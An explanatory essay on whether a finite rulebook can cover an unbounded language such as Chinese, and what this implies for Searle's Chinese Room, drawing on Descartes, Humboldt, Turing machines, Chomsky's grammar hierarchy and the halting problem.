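# Can finite rules capture an unbounded language, and what would that show about machine understanding?

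## What the question asks

Natural languages such as English and Chinese allow an unlimited number of sentences, because a speaker can always lengthen a sentence by adding another clause. Listeners understand many sentences they have never met. But everything that uses a language is finite. A brain has a limited number of cells, a program a limited number of instructions, and a rulebook a limited number of pages. Linguistics and the theory of computation both study how a finite system can cover an unlimited range of cases.

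The same contrast matters in a dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether a machine that converses well also understands the conversation. The best-known argument that it need not is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) introduced in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to argue that running a computer program is never enough by itself for understanding. Some critics answer that his example is undermined by the fact that language is unlimited. The dispute has become more pressing with large language models, programs that learn from great quantities of text and can converse on almost any subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether such models understand language, and still presents the Chinese Room as the classic argument.

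### Strings, languages and finite descriptions

A *string* is a finite sequence of symbols, such as the digits of a phone number. The symbols come from a fixed, finite alphabet, which could be ten digits, twenty-six letters or thousands of Chinese characters.

In the formal sense, a *language* is a set of strings. The definition goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) took a language to be a finite or infinite set of sentences, each of finite length and built from a finite alphabet. For example, the possible codes for a four-digit bicycle lock form a language of 10,000 strings. Unlike the everyday notion of a language, this definition leaves out what the strings mean and who uses them.

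A language is *unbounded* if it has no longest member. The whole numbers in ordinary decimal notation are an example, because adding a digit to the end of any numeral makes a longer one. For every numeral there is a longer one, but no numeral is longer than all the others. Each numeral is finite, even though the set of them is infinite. English is also unbounded if one sets aside the limits of memory and lifespan. "The cat slept" becomes "Ann thinks that the cat slept", then "Bob says that Ann thinks that the cat slept", and so on, and every sentence in the series is finite. Rules that cover an unbounded language therefore have to handle finite sentences of any length, but not infinite sentences.

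A language with a finite alphabet is infinite exactly when it is unbounded, meaning that its strings have no maximum length. An alphabet of *k* symbols gives *k*<sup>n</sup> strings of length *n*, so there are only finitely many strings up to any given length. With a cap on length, the number of possible sentences or conversations is therefore finite, though it may be enormous.

A *finite description* is a grammar, program or rulebook of fixed length that determines which strings belong to a set, or which output goes with each input. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year that is not divisible by 400. That one-sentence rule covers every year, however far in the future. Some sets of strings have no finite description. Chomsky required every grammar to be finite and pointed out that some languages, in the formal sense, therefore have no grammar.

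### Tables and procedures

Finite descriptions differ in how they work, and much of the argument about the Chinese Room turns on one such difference.

A *lookup table* stores a separate answer for each input. A café's price list is a lookup table. It gives a price for each item listed and none for any other item. A *procedure* is a fixed set of steps that one repeats to handle inputs of any length. Children learn one when they learn to add in columns. They add the digits on the right, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, move one column to the left, and repeat until no columns remain. Adding three-hundred-digit numbers takes more paper and time than adding three-digit numbers, but the instructions are the same.

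Logicians have a stricter notion, the effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines it as a finite number of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A human being must be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and without any insight or ingenuity. This describes the job of the person in Searle's room fairly well. The instructions have a fixed length, but there is no fixed limit on how much scratch paper a long input may require, so "finite rulebook" does not mean that the whole operation fits within a fixed space.

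A multiplication table for single-digit numbers has 100 entries, and each further digit multiplies the number of entries by a hundred, so a table for numbers of up to three digits has a million. The written method for long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers are. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) builds a general criterion on this contrast. A system "memorizes" if the length of its description grows with the number of its outputs, and it "knows" if the description stays fixed while the number of independent outputs (roughly, outputs that do not help to predict one another) grows without bound. The difference in growth is a fact about descriptions, but whether "knows" is the right word is disputed.

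Most procedures include small lookup tables. Long multiplication relies on the products of single digits, which schoolchildren learn by heart, but it is still a procedure because it does not need a separate entry for every multiplication problem. A system can therefore store a great deal and still have a procedure.

A device can also calculate without covering an unbounded range. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display does not store the answer to every addition, but it still cannot add nine-digit numbers. Choi discusses the adding circuits inside such devices. Doubling the length of the numbers a circuit can add takes about twice as many components. That is far less hardware than a table would need, but the hardware still has to grow with the range. By Choi's criterion, the circuit computes addition without knowing it. The range of sums a device can handle is therefore a separate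 question from how it produces the answers. On short sums, the calculator, a large enough table and a person adding in columns all give the same answers, so nobody could tell them apart from the answers alone.

### Three arguments under one name

In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook for manipulating them by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers that those outside cannot distinguish from a native speaker's. Searle concludes that since the person does not come to understand Chinese by following the rules, no computer understands Chinese merely by running them as a program.

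The term *generativity objection* covers a family of replies that start from the same two facts, that the language is unbounded and the rulebook is finite. ("Generativity" refers to the ability of a finite set of rules to generate an unlimited number of sentences.) The term doesn't belong to any one author, and people who reason this way often argue for quite different conclusions, so it helps to name the three main ones separately.

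The *impossibility argument* is that no finite rulebook could cover an unbounded language, so the room Searle describes could not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists the claim that the scenario is impossible among the established criticisms. The psychologist Robert French made a related argument in *The Chinese Room* (2000). He imagined someone asking how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or whether a mouthful of cola feels more like pins and needles in the foot or like cold water on the head. People answer easily because they have lived in human bodies and grown up among the sounds of their language. French argued that there are infinitely many such questions, that nobody could write down rules for all of them, and that a room comparable to a real computer has only finite space.

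French bases his argument on the breadth of human experience and very little on the length of sentences. An impossibility argument that rests on unboundedness alone would instead have to rule out every finite procedure for answering Chinese questions, as well as every finite table. If the room is impossible, Searle loses his example, but it does not follow that any computer understands anything. In fact, French thought the room's impossibility supported Searle's low opinion of programs that work by explicit symbolic rules.

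What might be called the *procedure argument* starts from the premise that a finite rulebook could cover the language, and concludes that the book must contain general procedures. The person in the room therefore cannot merely be finding each question in a list and copying out the reply. Choi gives a clear version using arithmetic. A Chinese speaker can ask a different question about every pair of whole numbers, so there are infinitely many questions. A table would need an entry for each, and every entry takes up space, but the book has finitely many pages. Its arithmetical part must therefore contain a method of calculation. Choi extends the reasoning to geography, history, hypothetical cases and the rest of open-ended conversation.

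This argument needs two things that the impossibility argument does not. The room must be able to answer questions of every length, not only the ones it happens to receive. Conversation must also resemble arithmetic in the relevant respect, although arithmetic has short known methods and undisputed right answers, while a remark in conversation can have many acceptable replies. The procedure argument counts against picturing the room as a giant phrasebook, but that may not be Searle's picture, since he calls the English rules "the program" and does not say that they form a list.

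The *understanding argument* adds that having such procedures is understanding, or at least good evidence of it. If understanding Chinese consists in having the right general procedures, then any system that has them understands, whatever it is like to work inside it. If the procedures are only evidence, they support the claim that the system understands, as a pupil's correct working suggests that the pupil has grasped the method, but other facts could outweigh them. Choi makes the stronger claim. After arguing that the rulebook must contain algorithms, Choi grants that whether this amounts to knowing depends on how one defines the word, and then defines it by growth. In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He replaced Searle's room with a much simpler one and argued that even there nothing could produce the behaviour without "appropriate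 mental qualities".

The understanding argument requires an account of what understanding is, and no fact about infinite sets or the length of rulebooks provides one. The disagreement is also most direct here with Searle, who allows the person in the room any formal program and says that the person still understands nothing.

Each of these arguments aims at a stronger conclusion than the one before. The impossibility argument concerns whether the room could exist, the procedure argument how it works, and the understanding argument whether it understands. The later arguments do not presuppose the earlier ones. Someone who accepts the impossibility argument cannot apply the procedure argument to an actual room, because that argument assumes that a finite rulebook covers the language. Accepting the procedure argument also does not commit anyone to the understanding argument.

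Writers often move from one of these arguments to another without saying so. In *Building the Chinese Room*, Gyges begins with a lookup book for messages of up to 100 characters, drawn from the 20,000 most common ones. There are about 10<sup>430</sup> possible messages and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the universe, so the book has to shrink. Gyges observes that it can shrink only if rules that exploit patterns in Chinese, such as which words refer to people, replace entries. This is a procedure argument, although it starts from a very large number rather than infinity. Gyges then describes the new rules as understanding that has gone into the book, which is the understanding argument. He ends by claiming that nobody could build a room anything like the one Searle describes, but that the system as a whole would nevertheless understand Chinese. Readers may well agree with some of these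 claims and not others, and they can say which only if the steps are separate.

Searle admits that understanding comes in degrees. He says he understands English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. Understanding a sentence means grasping what it is about, whereas being conscious means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Searle's later writings tie the two closely together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who reject this tie can hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any human language.

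## Finite mechanisms and endless replies, 1637 to 1950

### Descartes and the talking machine

People doubted whether a machine could hold a conversation long before there were computers. The French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) thought of the human body as a machine, like the automata that craftsmen of his day built, but far better made. This raised the question of how to tell a real person from a machine in human shape, and in *A Discourse on Method* (1637) he proposed two tests.

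Descartes's first test was speech. He allowed that a machine might utter words when touched, asking what we want if touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt if touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange its words to reply fittingly to whatever someone says to it, as even the dullest people can. He argued that a voice is neither enough for conversation nor necessary for it, since magpies and parrots pronounce words without conversing, while deaf people who cannot speak invent signs to make themselves understood.

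The second test is range of action. Descartes thought that a machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps time more exactly, but that it would fail at others, showing that it does not act from knowledge. He argued that human reason is a universal instrument that serves on every occasion, whereas the parts of a machine need "a particular arrangement for each particular action". He therefore concluded that it is "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough different parts to cope with everything in life as we do. By this he meant impossible for all practical purposes, not self-contradictory.

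Descartes attached this reason to the second test, but it supports the first as well. Applied to speech, the argument runs:

1. A machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action.
2. Replying fittingly to a remark is an action, and different remarks call for different replies.
3. People can say so many different things that no machine could contain an arrangement for every reply.
4. So no machine can reply fittingly to whatever people say.

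This early form of the impossibility argument, like French's version, rests on the variety of things people can ask, not on the length of sentences. It requires only that the number of possible remarks be too large for any machine, not that it be infinite.

Descartes's first premise, that a machine needs a separate mechanism for each reply, as in a lookup table, later proved false. Column addition is a counterexample, because a single method gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. If a machine can carry out such a method, the number of its arrangements does not limit how many different things it can do. Descartes's conclusion could still be true, but it would need a different argument.

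### Humboldt's "finite means"

In a work on the diversity of human languages published in 1836, the Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835) wrote that language must "make infinite use of finite means". Linguists often quote the phrase to express the idea that a finite set of rules yields infinitely many sentences.

Humboldt meant something broader than an infinite number of sentences. Chomsky quotes the remark with its context in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). There, "infinite" describes the domain that language has to deal with, which is everything that can be thought. According to Humboldt, language can cover this domain because a single productive power of the mind gives rise to both language and thought.

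Humboldt did, however, argue that no human memory could store the vocabulary of a language unless the speaker also carried within them the key to forming the words. This resembles the procedure argument, but it relies on the limits of memory instead of the limits of a rulebook. He also wrote that a language fixes only the governing form of sentences and leaves their individual shape to the speaker's choice. Descartes's first test was about replies, and rules of this kind determine what a speaker can say without determining which reply the speaker gives.

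Scholars disagree about how far Humboldt anticipated Chomsky's generative grammar, the project of writing finite sets of rules that produce all and only the sentences of a language. Chomsky credited him with seeing that a fixed, finite system of principles lies behind the endless variety of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt* calls it misleading to identify his thought with generative grammar. Humboldt regarded language as an activity that is real only in the moment of speaking and that shows its true nature in living discourse. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky said that a proper understanding of how finite means allow infinite use had to wait for modern work on the foundations of mathematics.

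### Turing's machine

As part of that work, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) showed in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) that no general method can decide which formulas of a standard logical system are provable. To prove this, he had to define exactly what a general method is, and he began with a person calculating on paper.

Turing reduced the paper to a tape, a single strip of squares. The person can see only a limited number of squares at once, uses a finite number of symbols, and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". Turing argued that if there were infinitely many symbols or states, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. He thought this restriction mattered little. Someone who can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number can still compare them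 digit by digit, and can write more symbols on the tape instead of entering a more complicated state of mind.

A *Turing machine* does the same work mechanically. It has a finite number of states and a finite table of instructions, and it scans one square of the tape at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine which line of the table it follows. That line specifies whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it stays where it is or moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has only four states and a four-line table, but it prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever.

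The machine below adds 1 to a binary number. It has the same components as Turing's own examples but is not one of them. Binary notation uses only the digits 0 and 1. Its columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the right, so 1011 means 8 + 2 + 1, or eleven. The machine starts on the leftmost digit in the state "find end".

| State | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find end | 0 | Move right | Find end |
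| Find end | 1 | Move right | Find end |
| Find end | Blank | Move left | Add |
| Add | 1 | Print 0, move left | Add |
| Add | 0 | Print 1 | Stop |
| Add | Blank | Print 1 | Stop |

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine passes over the four digits, reaches the blank square after them, steps back onto the last digit and enters the state "add". It changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, does the same to the next 1, then changes the next digit, a 0, to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100 (twelve). Given 111 (seven), it changes all three 1s to 0s and prints a 1 in the blank square to their left, giving 1000 (eight).

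The same six lines work for numbers of any length. Every binary number ends in a run of 1s, possibly of length zero, with a 0 or a blank to its left. A run of *k* 1s is worth 2<sup>k</sup> − 1. Adding 1 makes 2<sup>k</sup>, which in binary is a 1 followed by *k* 0s. The machine therefore has to turn the run into 0s, put a 1 to its left and leave everything else alone, and the lines for "add" do this. Anyone can check this from the table of instructions without trying any long numbers. A lookup table for the same task would need more than a million entries just for numbers of up to 20 binary digits.

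### One machine for every program

A defender of Descartes could fall back on the weaker premise that each *kind* of task needs its own machine, even if one arrangement can serve for every addition. The six-line machine can only add 1, and conversation involves a great many kinds of task.

Turing's paper also answers this weaker version. He showed how to write the instructions of any of his machines as a string of letters or as a whole number. The machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately becomes a 47-digit number. He then designed a *universal machine*, which can do the work of any other machine whose description is on its tape. It keeps a record of the other machine's state, its tape and the square it is scanning. At each step it searches the description for the instruction that applies, writes a new record and prints any digit the other machine would have printed.

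The universal machine's table of instructions never changes. To give it a new task, one changes only the marks on the tape. Modern computers work on the same principle, which is why one laptop can play chess and do accounts. So a mechanism can, after all, be a universal instrument of a sort, although there are sets of strings that no program captures.

A universal machine needs a program to hold a conversation, and Turing had no such program in 1936. The machine can run a program that looks up stored replies or one that works them out, so its universality does not determine what kind of program conversation would need.

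### Counting the instructions and the paper

A Turing machine's tape is unlimited, but the machine has used only finitely many squares at any moment. Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that one can imagine adding more storage as a computer needs it. The instructions and the workspace therefore have to be counted separately. To add 1 to a number with *n* digits, the machine above needs at most *n* + 2 squares and 2*n* + 2 steps. Both limits grow with the number of digits, while the instructions remain six lines long. With only ten squares of tape, the machine would fail on long numbers, and adding tape would fix this without any new instructions.

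Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a person who follows a book of rules and has an unlimited supply of paper, much like the person in Searle's room thirty years later. To show how a short book can control a long process, he described a mother who wants her son Tommy to ask at the cobbler's every morning whether her shoes are ready. She can tell him each day, or she can put up one notice in the hall for him to read whenever he leaves for school and to destroy once he has the shoes. A program repeats its instructions in the same way, so it can take far more steps than it has instructions.

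A fixed amount of paper allows only a finite number of possible situations, but that number can be enormous. Turing imagined 100 sheets, each with 50 lines and room for 30 digits on a line, which can be filled in 10<sup>150,000</sup> ways. Every real computer and every brain has a limit of this kind. The claim that a finite rulebook can cover an unbounded language is therefore about the instructions, and it assumes that more paper is always available. Claims about what an actual person or computer can do must also take the limited paper into account, and the same applies to language models with external memory.

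Turing also suggested that people believe machines can do only a narrow range of things because the machines they have seen were each built for one limited purpose, and they assume all machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to small storage, and said that to deny a machine much diversity of behaviour is just to say that it cannot have much storage capacity. This goes a little too far, because a machine with plenty of storage still needs a suitable program. But his explanation helps explain why Descartes's premise seemed so natural.

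In Turing's "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage would be enough for a machine to play it well, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much. He therefore proposed building a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it.

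### Rules for every circumstance

One objection Turing considered, the argument from informality of behaviour, is that people cannot be machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both appear together. Another rule might be to stop in that case, which seems safest, but this could cause a new difficulty later. Turing agreed that it appears impossible to write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

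As Turing reconstructed the argument, people would be no better than machines if they regulated their lives by a definite set of rules, but they have no such rules, so they are not machines. This is a fallacy, because there might be machines that don't operate by rules of that kind either. It is like arguing that since every poodle is a dog and Rex is not a poodle, Rex is not a dog.

Turing suspected that the argument owed some of its appeal to a confusion between *rules of conduct* and *laws of behaviour*. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A machine must be subject to laws of behaviour, so if people were subject to no complete set of such laws, they would not be machines. But the lack of complete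 rules of conduct is no evidence that complete laws of behaviour are lacking too. We can find laws of behaviour only by scientific observation, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough and that there were none.

Turing supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Trying every sixteen-digit number at two seconds each would take roughly 600 million years. The program was far too small to store an answer for each number, so it had to calculate its replies. A short set of instructions can therefore govern behaviour in which an observer finds no rule.

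The distinction also applies to the rulebook in Searle's room. Rules for handling symbols do not have to specify what to say in each situation, just as no line of the adding machine's table contains eleven or twelve. So French's doubt that anyone could write down rules for every question about human experience does not show that no program could answer such questions.

Turing's reply still leaves a gap, because something can obey laws of behaviour without being a digital computer. He accepted that the nervous system does not move in separate steps as a computer does, and answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value such a machine would give for π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would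 find it very difficult to tell the two apart. Similarly, to pass as human in conversation, a program only has to give replies that a person might have given, not the exact words that a particular person would have used.

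## Finite grammars for infinitely many sentences, 1956 to 1965

A Turing machine needs only six lines of instructions to add 1 to any whole number. In the 1950s linguists began to write finite sets of rules that could likewise produce infinitely many sentences. Chomsky explained why in *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959). The languages that interest linguists are infinite sets, so linguists can study their structure only through the finite devices that produce their sentences.

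### A grammar with seven rules

The following grammar produces a small part of English. Italicized words are placeholders, and each rule lets you replace the placeholder on its left with whatever is on its right.

1. *sentence* → it is raining
2. *sentence* → *name* *verb* that *sentence*
3. *name* → Ann
4. *name* → Bob
5. *name* → Carla
6. *verb* → thinks
7. *verb* → says

A derivation begins with the placeholder *sentence* and ends when no placeholders remain. Here is one, with the rule used at each step:

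| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | *sentence* |
| 2 | *name* *verb* that *sentence* |
| 3 | Ann *verb* that *sentence* |
| 6 | Ann thinks that *sentence* |
| 2 | Ann thinks that *name* *verb* that *sentence* |
| 4 | Ann thinks that Bob *verb* that *sentence* |
| 7 | Ann thinks that Bob says that *sentence* |
| 1 | Ann thinks that Bob says that it is raining |

The depth of a sentence is the number of times its derivation uses rule 2. The sentence above has depth two. Each use of rule 2 involves choosing one of three names and one of two verbs, which gives six combinations. Different choices always give different sentences, so there is one sentence at depth zero, six at depth one, 36 at depth two, and 6<sup>d</sup> at depth *d*. At depth ten there are 60,466,176 sentences, each 33 words long. The rules don't limit how many times a derivation can use rule 2, so there is no longest sentence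 and the set is infinite.

Rule 2 is *recursive*, meaning that its result contains the placeholder it replaced, so the rule can apply again. Without it, the grammar produces only "it is raining". In general, a grammar produces a finite set of sentences if no placeholder can ever lead back to itself. A chain of replacements can then pass through each placeholder only once. If there are *p* placeholders and no rule puts in more than *m* symbols, a chain has at most *p* steps and a sentence has at most *m*<sup>p</sup> symbols, so the set is finite.

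A grammar without recursion can also imitate it up to a fixed depth. Eleven numbered placeholders replace *sentence*, so that *sentence-10* leads to *sentence-9*, and so on down to *sentence-0*, which can only become "it is raining". This grammar has 26 rules and produces exactly the 72,559,411 sentences with a depth of ten or less. A grammar thus needs recursion to produce an infinite set, but not to describe a very large finite set briefly. In 1956 Chomsky argued that linguists treat languages as infinite mainly because it simplifies the description, and that a grammar of a natural language without recursion would be little better than a list. The second claim would be too strong for the small grammar here, since 26 rules are far shorter than a list of 72 million sentences, but the recursive version is shorter still.

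### What a device has to remember

A grammar can cover so many sentences because it ignores most of the differences between them. For example, someone who has heard "Ann thinks that" and someone who has heard "Bob says that Carla thinks that" can expect the same continuations. In *The Chomsky Hierarchy*, the linguist Tim Hunter (2020) builds his account of grammars on this idea. He explains that a grammar that tracked every difference would amount to a finite list, while one that ignored every difference would allow words in any order.

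A *finite-state device* has no memory beyond its current state. One with six states can check the seven-rule grammar's sentences word by word, because it has to track only whether a new clause may begin, whether it has just read a name or a verb, or how far it has got through "it is raining". A small, fixed memory is therefore enough to handle at least some infinite languages.

Other patterns need more. An "if" must be followed by a "then", and an "either" by an "or". One can put an "either … or" sentence between "if" and "then", another "if … then" sentence inside that, and so on, and each opening word must still be matched with its own closing word. The simplest version of this pattern is the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on.

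No finite-state device accepts every string of a's followed by an equal number of b's and rejects all other strings. To see why, consider a device with *k* states that is restarted before each input and given one a, then two a's, and so on up to *k* + 1. There are more inputs than states, so two of them, with *i* and *j* a's, must leave the device in the same state. If it accepts *i* a's followed by *i* b's, as it should, it will also accept *j* a's followed by *i* b's, which is wrong because *i* and *j* are different. Adding states can allow the device to handle longer strings correctly, but the same argument applies to any finite number of states. In Hunter's illustration, a device that cannot distinguish 73 a's from 94 will accept 94 a's followed by 73 b's.

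Two rules do what no number of states can:

- *S* → ab
- *S* → a*S*b

Applying the second rule twice gives a*S*b and then aa*S*bb, and applying the first rule then gives aaabbb. Each rule adds an a and a b together, one at each end, so their numbers stay equal without any counting. A device can check such strings by adding a counter to a pile for every a and removing one for every b, using the same instructions however large the pile grows.

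Chomsky used "if … then" and similar constructions to argue that English is not a finite-state language. His argument assumes that grammar sets no limit to nesting. He granted that if one decreed a maximum sentence length, English would have a finite-state grammar, since a list of sentences is a trivial example of one, but he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be of much interest. Some linguists have since doubted that natural languages are infinite at all.

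He sorted grammars by the rules they allow, and this classification became known as the *Chomsky hierarchy*. Each type includes the ones above it in the table, apart from technicalities about the empty string.

| Type | What a rule may do | What a device must remember | A set that needs this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, finite-state | Replace a placeholder with a symbol, or with a symbol and one placeholder | Which of a fixed number of states it is in | Strings with an odd number of a's |
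| 2, context-free | Replace a placeholder with any non-empty string | A pile of unfinished items, of which it can reach only the top one | Some a's, then equally many b's |
| 1, context-sensitive | Do the same, but only between specified neighbours | Notes that take up space in proportion to the length of the string | A string of a's and b's, then an exact copy of it |
| 0, unrestricted | Replace any string of symbols with any other | Notes of unlimited length | Programs that eventually stop, with their inputs |

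Context-free grammars can produce a string followed by its mirror image but not a string followed by a copy. This is because the last item put on the pile is the first to come off, so the device gets the string back in reverse. Some human languages seem to need the copying pattern. Hunter cites a Swiss German construction in which the links between words that belong together cross instead of nesting. The linguist Stuart Shieber analysed it in 1985.

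Type 0 grammars are as powerful as Turing machines. Hunter gives one with nine rules that generates strings of a's whose lengths are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). A marker moves through the string from left to right, replacing each a with two, and then another marker moves back to the left edge to begin again, much as Turing's machine moves along its tape.

A different way to economize on memory is to keep only the last few words and use counts from a large sample of text to find which word tends to come next. The psychologist George Miller and Chomsky examined the weaknesses of this method in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963). They give an ordinary sentence that begins "The people who called" and does not reach its main verb, "are", until the seventeenth word. To choose "are" rather than "is", the device must remember "people", fifteen words earlier.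 Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>45</sup> sequences of fifteen words, so no sample of text could provide counts for them all. The grammar also has a finite memory, but to choose the verb it needs to remember only that the subject is plural.

### More sets than descriptions

Since every grammar is finite, Chomsky inferred that some languages have no grammar. A counting argument shows why, and also shows that the great majority of languages have none.

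All strings over a finite alphabet fit in a single list, with shorter strings first and strings of the same length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection *countable* if all its members fit in such a list. Every grammar, program or rulebook is itself a string of symbols, so these finite descriptions are countable too.

But no list can contain every set of strings. The table below shows how a list might begin, with four sets of strings of a's and b's, and which of the first four strings belong to each set.

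| Set | a | b | aa | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strings that contain an a | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| 2. Strings of even length | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| 3. Strings that end in b | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| 4. Strings without a b | yes | no | yes | **no** |
| New set | no | yes | yes | yes |

Reversing every answer on the bold diagonal gives the new set. It differs from set 1 on the string a, from set 2 on b, from set 3 on aa and from set 4 on ab. If the list is infinite, so is the diagonal, and the new set still differs from every listed set on at least one string. So the sets of strings are *uncountable*, and some have no finite description.

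It follows that most sets have no description. If the sets without a description were countable, alternating between a list of them and the list of described sets would produce a list of every set, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same comparison for numbers: programs are countable but real numbers are not, so some real numbers have digits that no program can print.

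The argument is only about the number of sets. It gives no example of a set without a description, and no reason to think that Chinese, or any other set people care about, lacks one.

### Listing and deciding

The *halting problem* provides definite examples. Some programs finish, while others, like Turing's machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, run for ever. The problem is to find a method that determines, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

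No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. Suppose there were one, called Tester. We could use it to build another, called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs Tester to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the result is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the result is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Tester predicts. Tester is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

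A program can, however, list every program-and-input pair that stops. It runs the first pair for one step, then the first two pairs for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, and writes down each pair that finishes. Every pair that stops will eventually appear on the list, but nobody can tell from the list whether a pair that has not appeared yet ever will.

*Generating* a set (listing its members) is therefore a different task from *deciding* it (determining whether any given item belongs). The logician Emil Post, whose work was one source of Chomsky's term "generate", proved in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) that a program can decide a set exactly when programs can generate both the set and its complement (everything outside it). Given both lists, one takes an entry from each in turn until the item being tested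 appears, as it must on one list or the other. Conversely, a program that decides the set can go through all possible items and sort them into the two lists.

No program decides which pairs stop, so no program can generate the pairs that run forever. No grammar of any type produces them, although a few English words can define them. A finite description in the sense that matters here has to provide a method, which a clear definition does not always do.

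The true statements of arithmetic, such as "2 + 3 = 5" and "there is no largest prime number", are another example. The logician Kurt Gödel found a way to express facts about symbols as statements about whole numbers, and his method can be used to translate "this program stops on this input" into arithmetic. Suppose a program could generate all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. To find out whether another program stops, we could run the generator until either the translated statement or its negation appeared. One of them is true, so one would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So no finite set of axioms and rules yields all the truths of arithmetic without any falsehoods.

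A program can decide whether a grammar of type 1, 2 or 3 generates a given string, because no rule in these grammars makes a string shorter. To check a string of 20 symbols, the program only has to consider derivations that pass through strings of 20 symbols or fewer, and there are finitely many such strings. Type 0 rules can delete symbols, so even a short string may have an enormously long derivation.

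Post pointed out that any finite set is decidable too, because one can compare an item with each member in turn. He added that this shows only that a method exists. Someone may be unable to find out what the members are. Similarly, there are finitely many conversations below a fixed length, so a table with a fitting reply to each exists mathematically, even if nobody could ever compile it.

### Finding a fitting reply

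The rulebook in Searle's room has to do more than generate or recognize Chinese sentences. A perfect grammar of Chinese would do both, but it wouldn't supply the answer to a question such as how to get to the station. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky wrote that language essentially provides the means to express indefinitely many thoughts and to go on "reacting appropriately in an indefinite range of new situations". A generative grammar is a theory of the rules that make the first possible. The room has to do the second, which is close to what Descartes's test of speech requires.

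The room must produce a fitting reply to any conversation so far. Several replies may be equally good, but the rulebook has to produce only one. If a program could decide whether a given reply fits a given conversation, another program could do the room's job by going through all possible strings, shortest first, and sending the first one that fits. This would be hopelessly slow, but the instructions would be finite, and the method would always find a fitting reply if one existed.

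The converse does not hold, because a system can reply well without being able to judge every possible reply. This matters because people can ask about anything, including whether a given program ever stops, and no program can answer every such question correctly (the halting problem). But the room only has to talk like a native speaker, and a native speaker shown ten pages of obscure code may well say "I have no idea". So the existence of uncomputable sets does not show that fitting replies are uncomputable, even though people can talk about those sets.

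No one knows whether a program could give a fitting reply to every possible conversation. The *Church–Turing thesis* holds that a Turing machine can carry out any pencil-and-paper method of the kind logicians call effective. It does not establish whether brains work by such methods. Many people still assume that such a program must be possible, because the brain is a physical system and, in a loose version of the thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything computable. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls it a common error to think that Turing's results entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Pigliucci (2013) quotes him on this point against computational theories of mind. Someone who denies that the mind is computable still has to explain what else it might be. Elwes (2012), in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, lists some options, including an extra metaphysical ingredient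 and a brain that somehow computes what no Turing machine can, though he doubts the latter.

Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no argument that cognition is uncomputable has won general acceptance either, unlike the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. One argument he discusses is by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who used Gödel's work in 1961 to argue that, for any consistent machine that proves statements of arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine cannot prove but that we can see to be true. Critics reply that we can see this only if we know that the machine is consistent, and for a complicated machine we may have no way of knowing.

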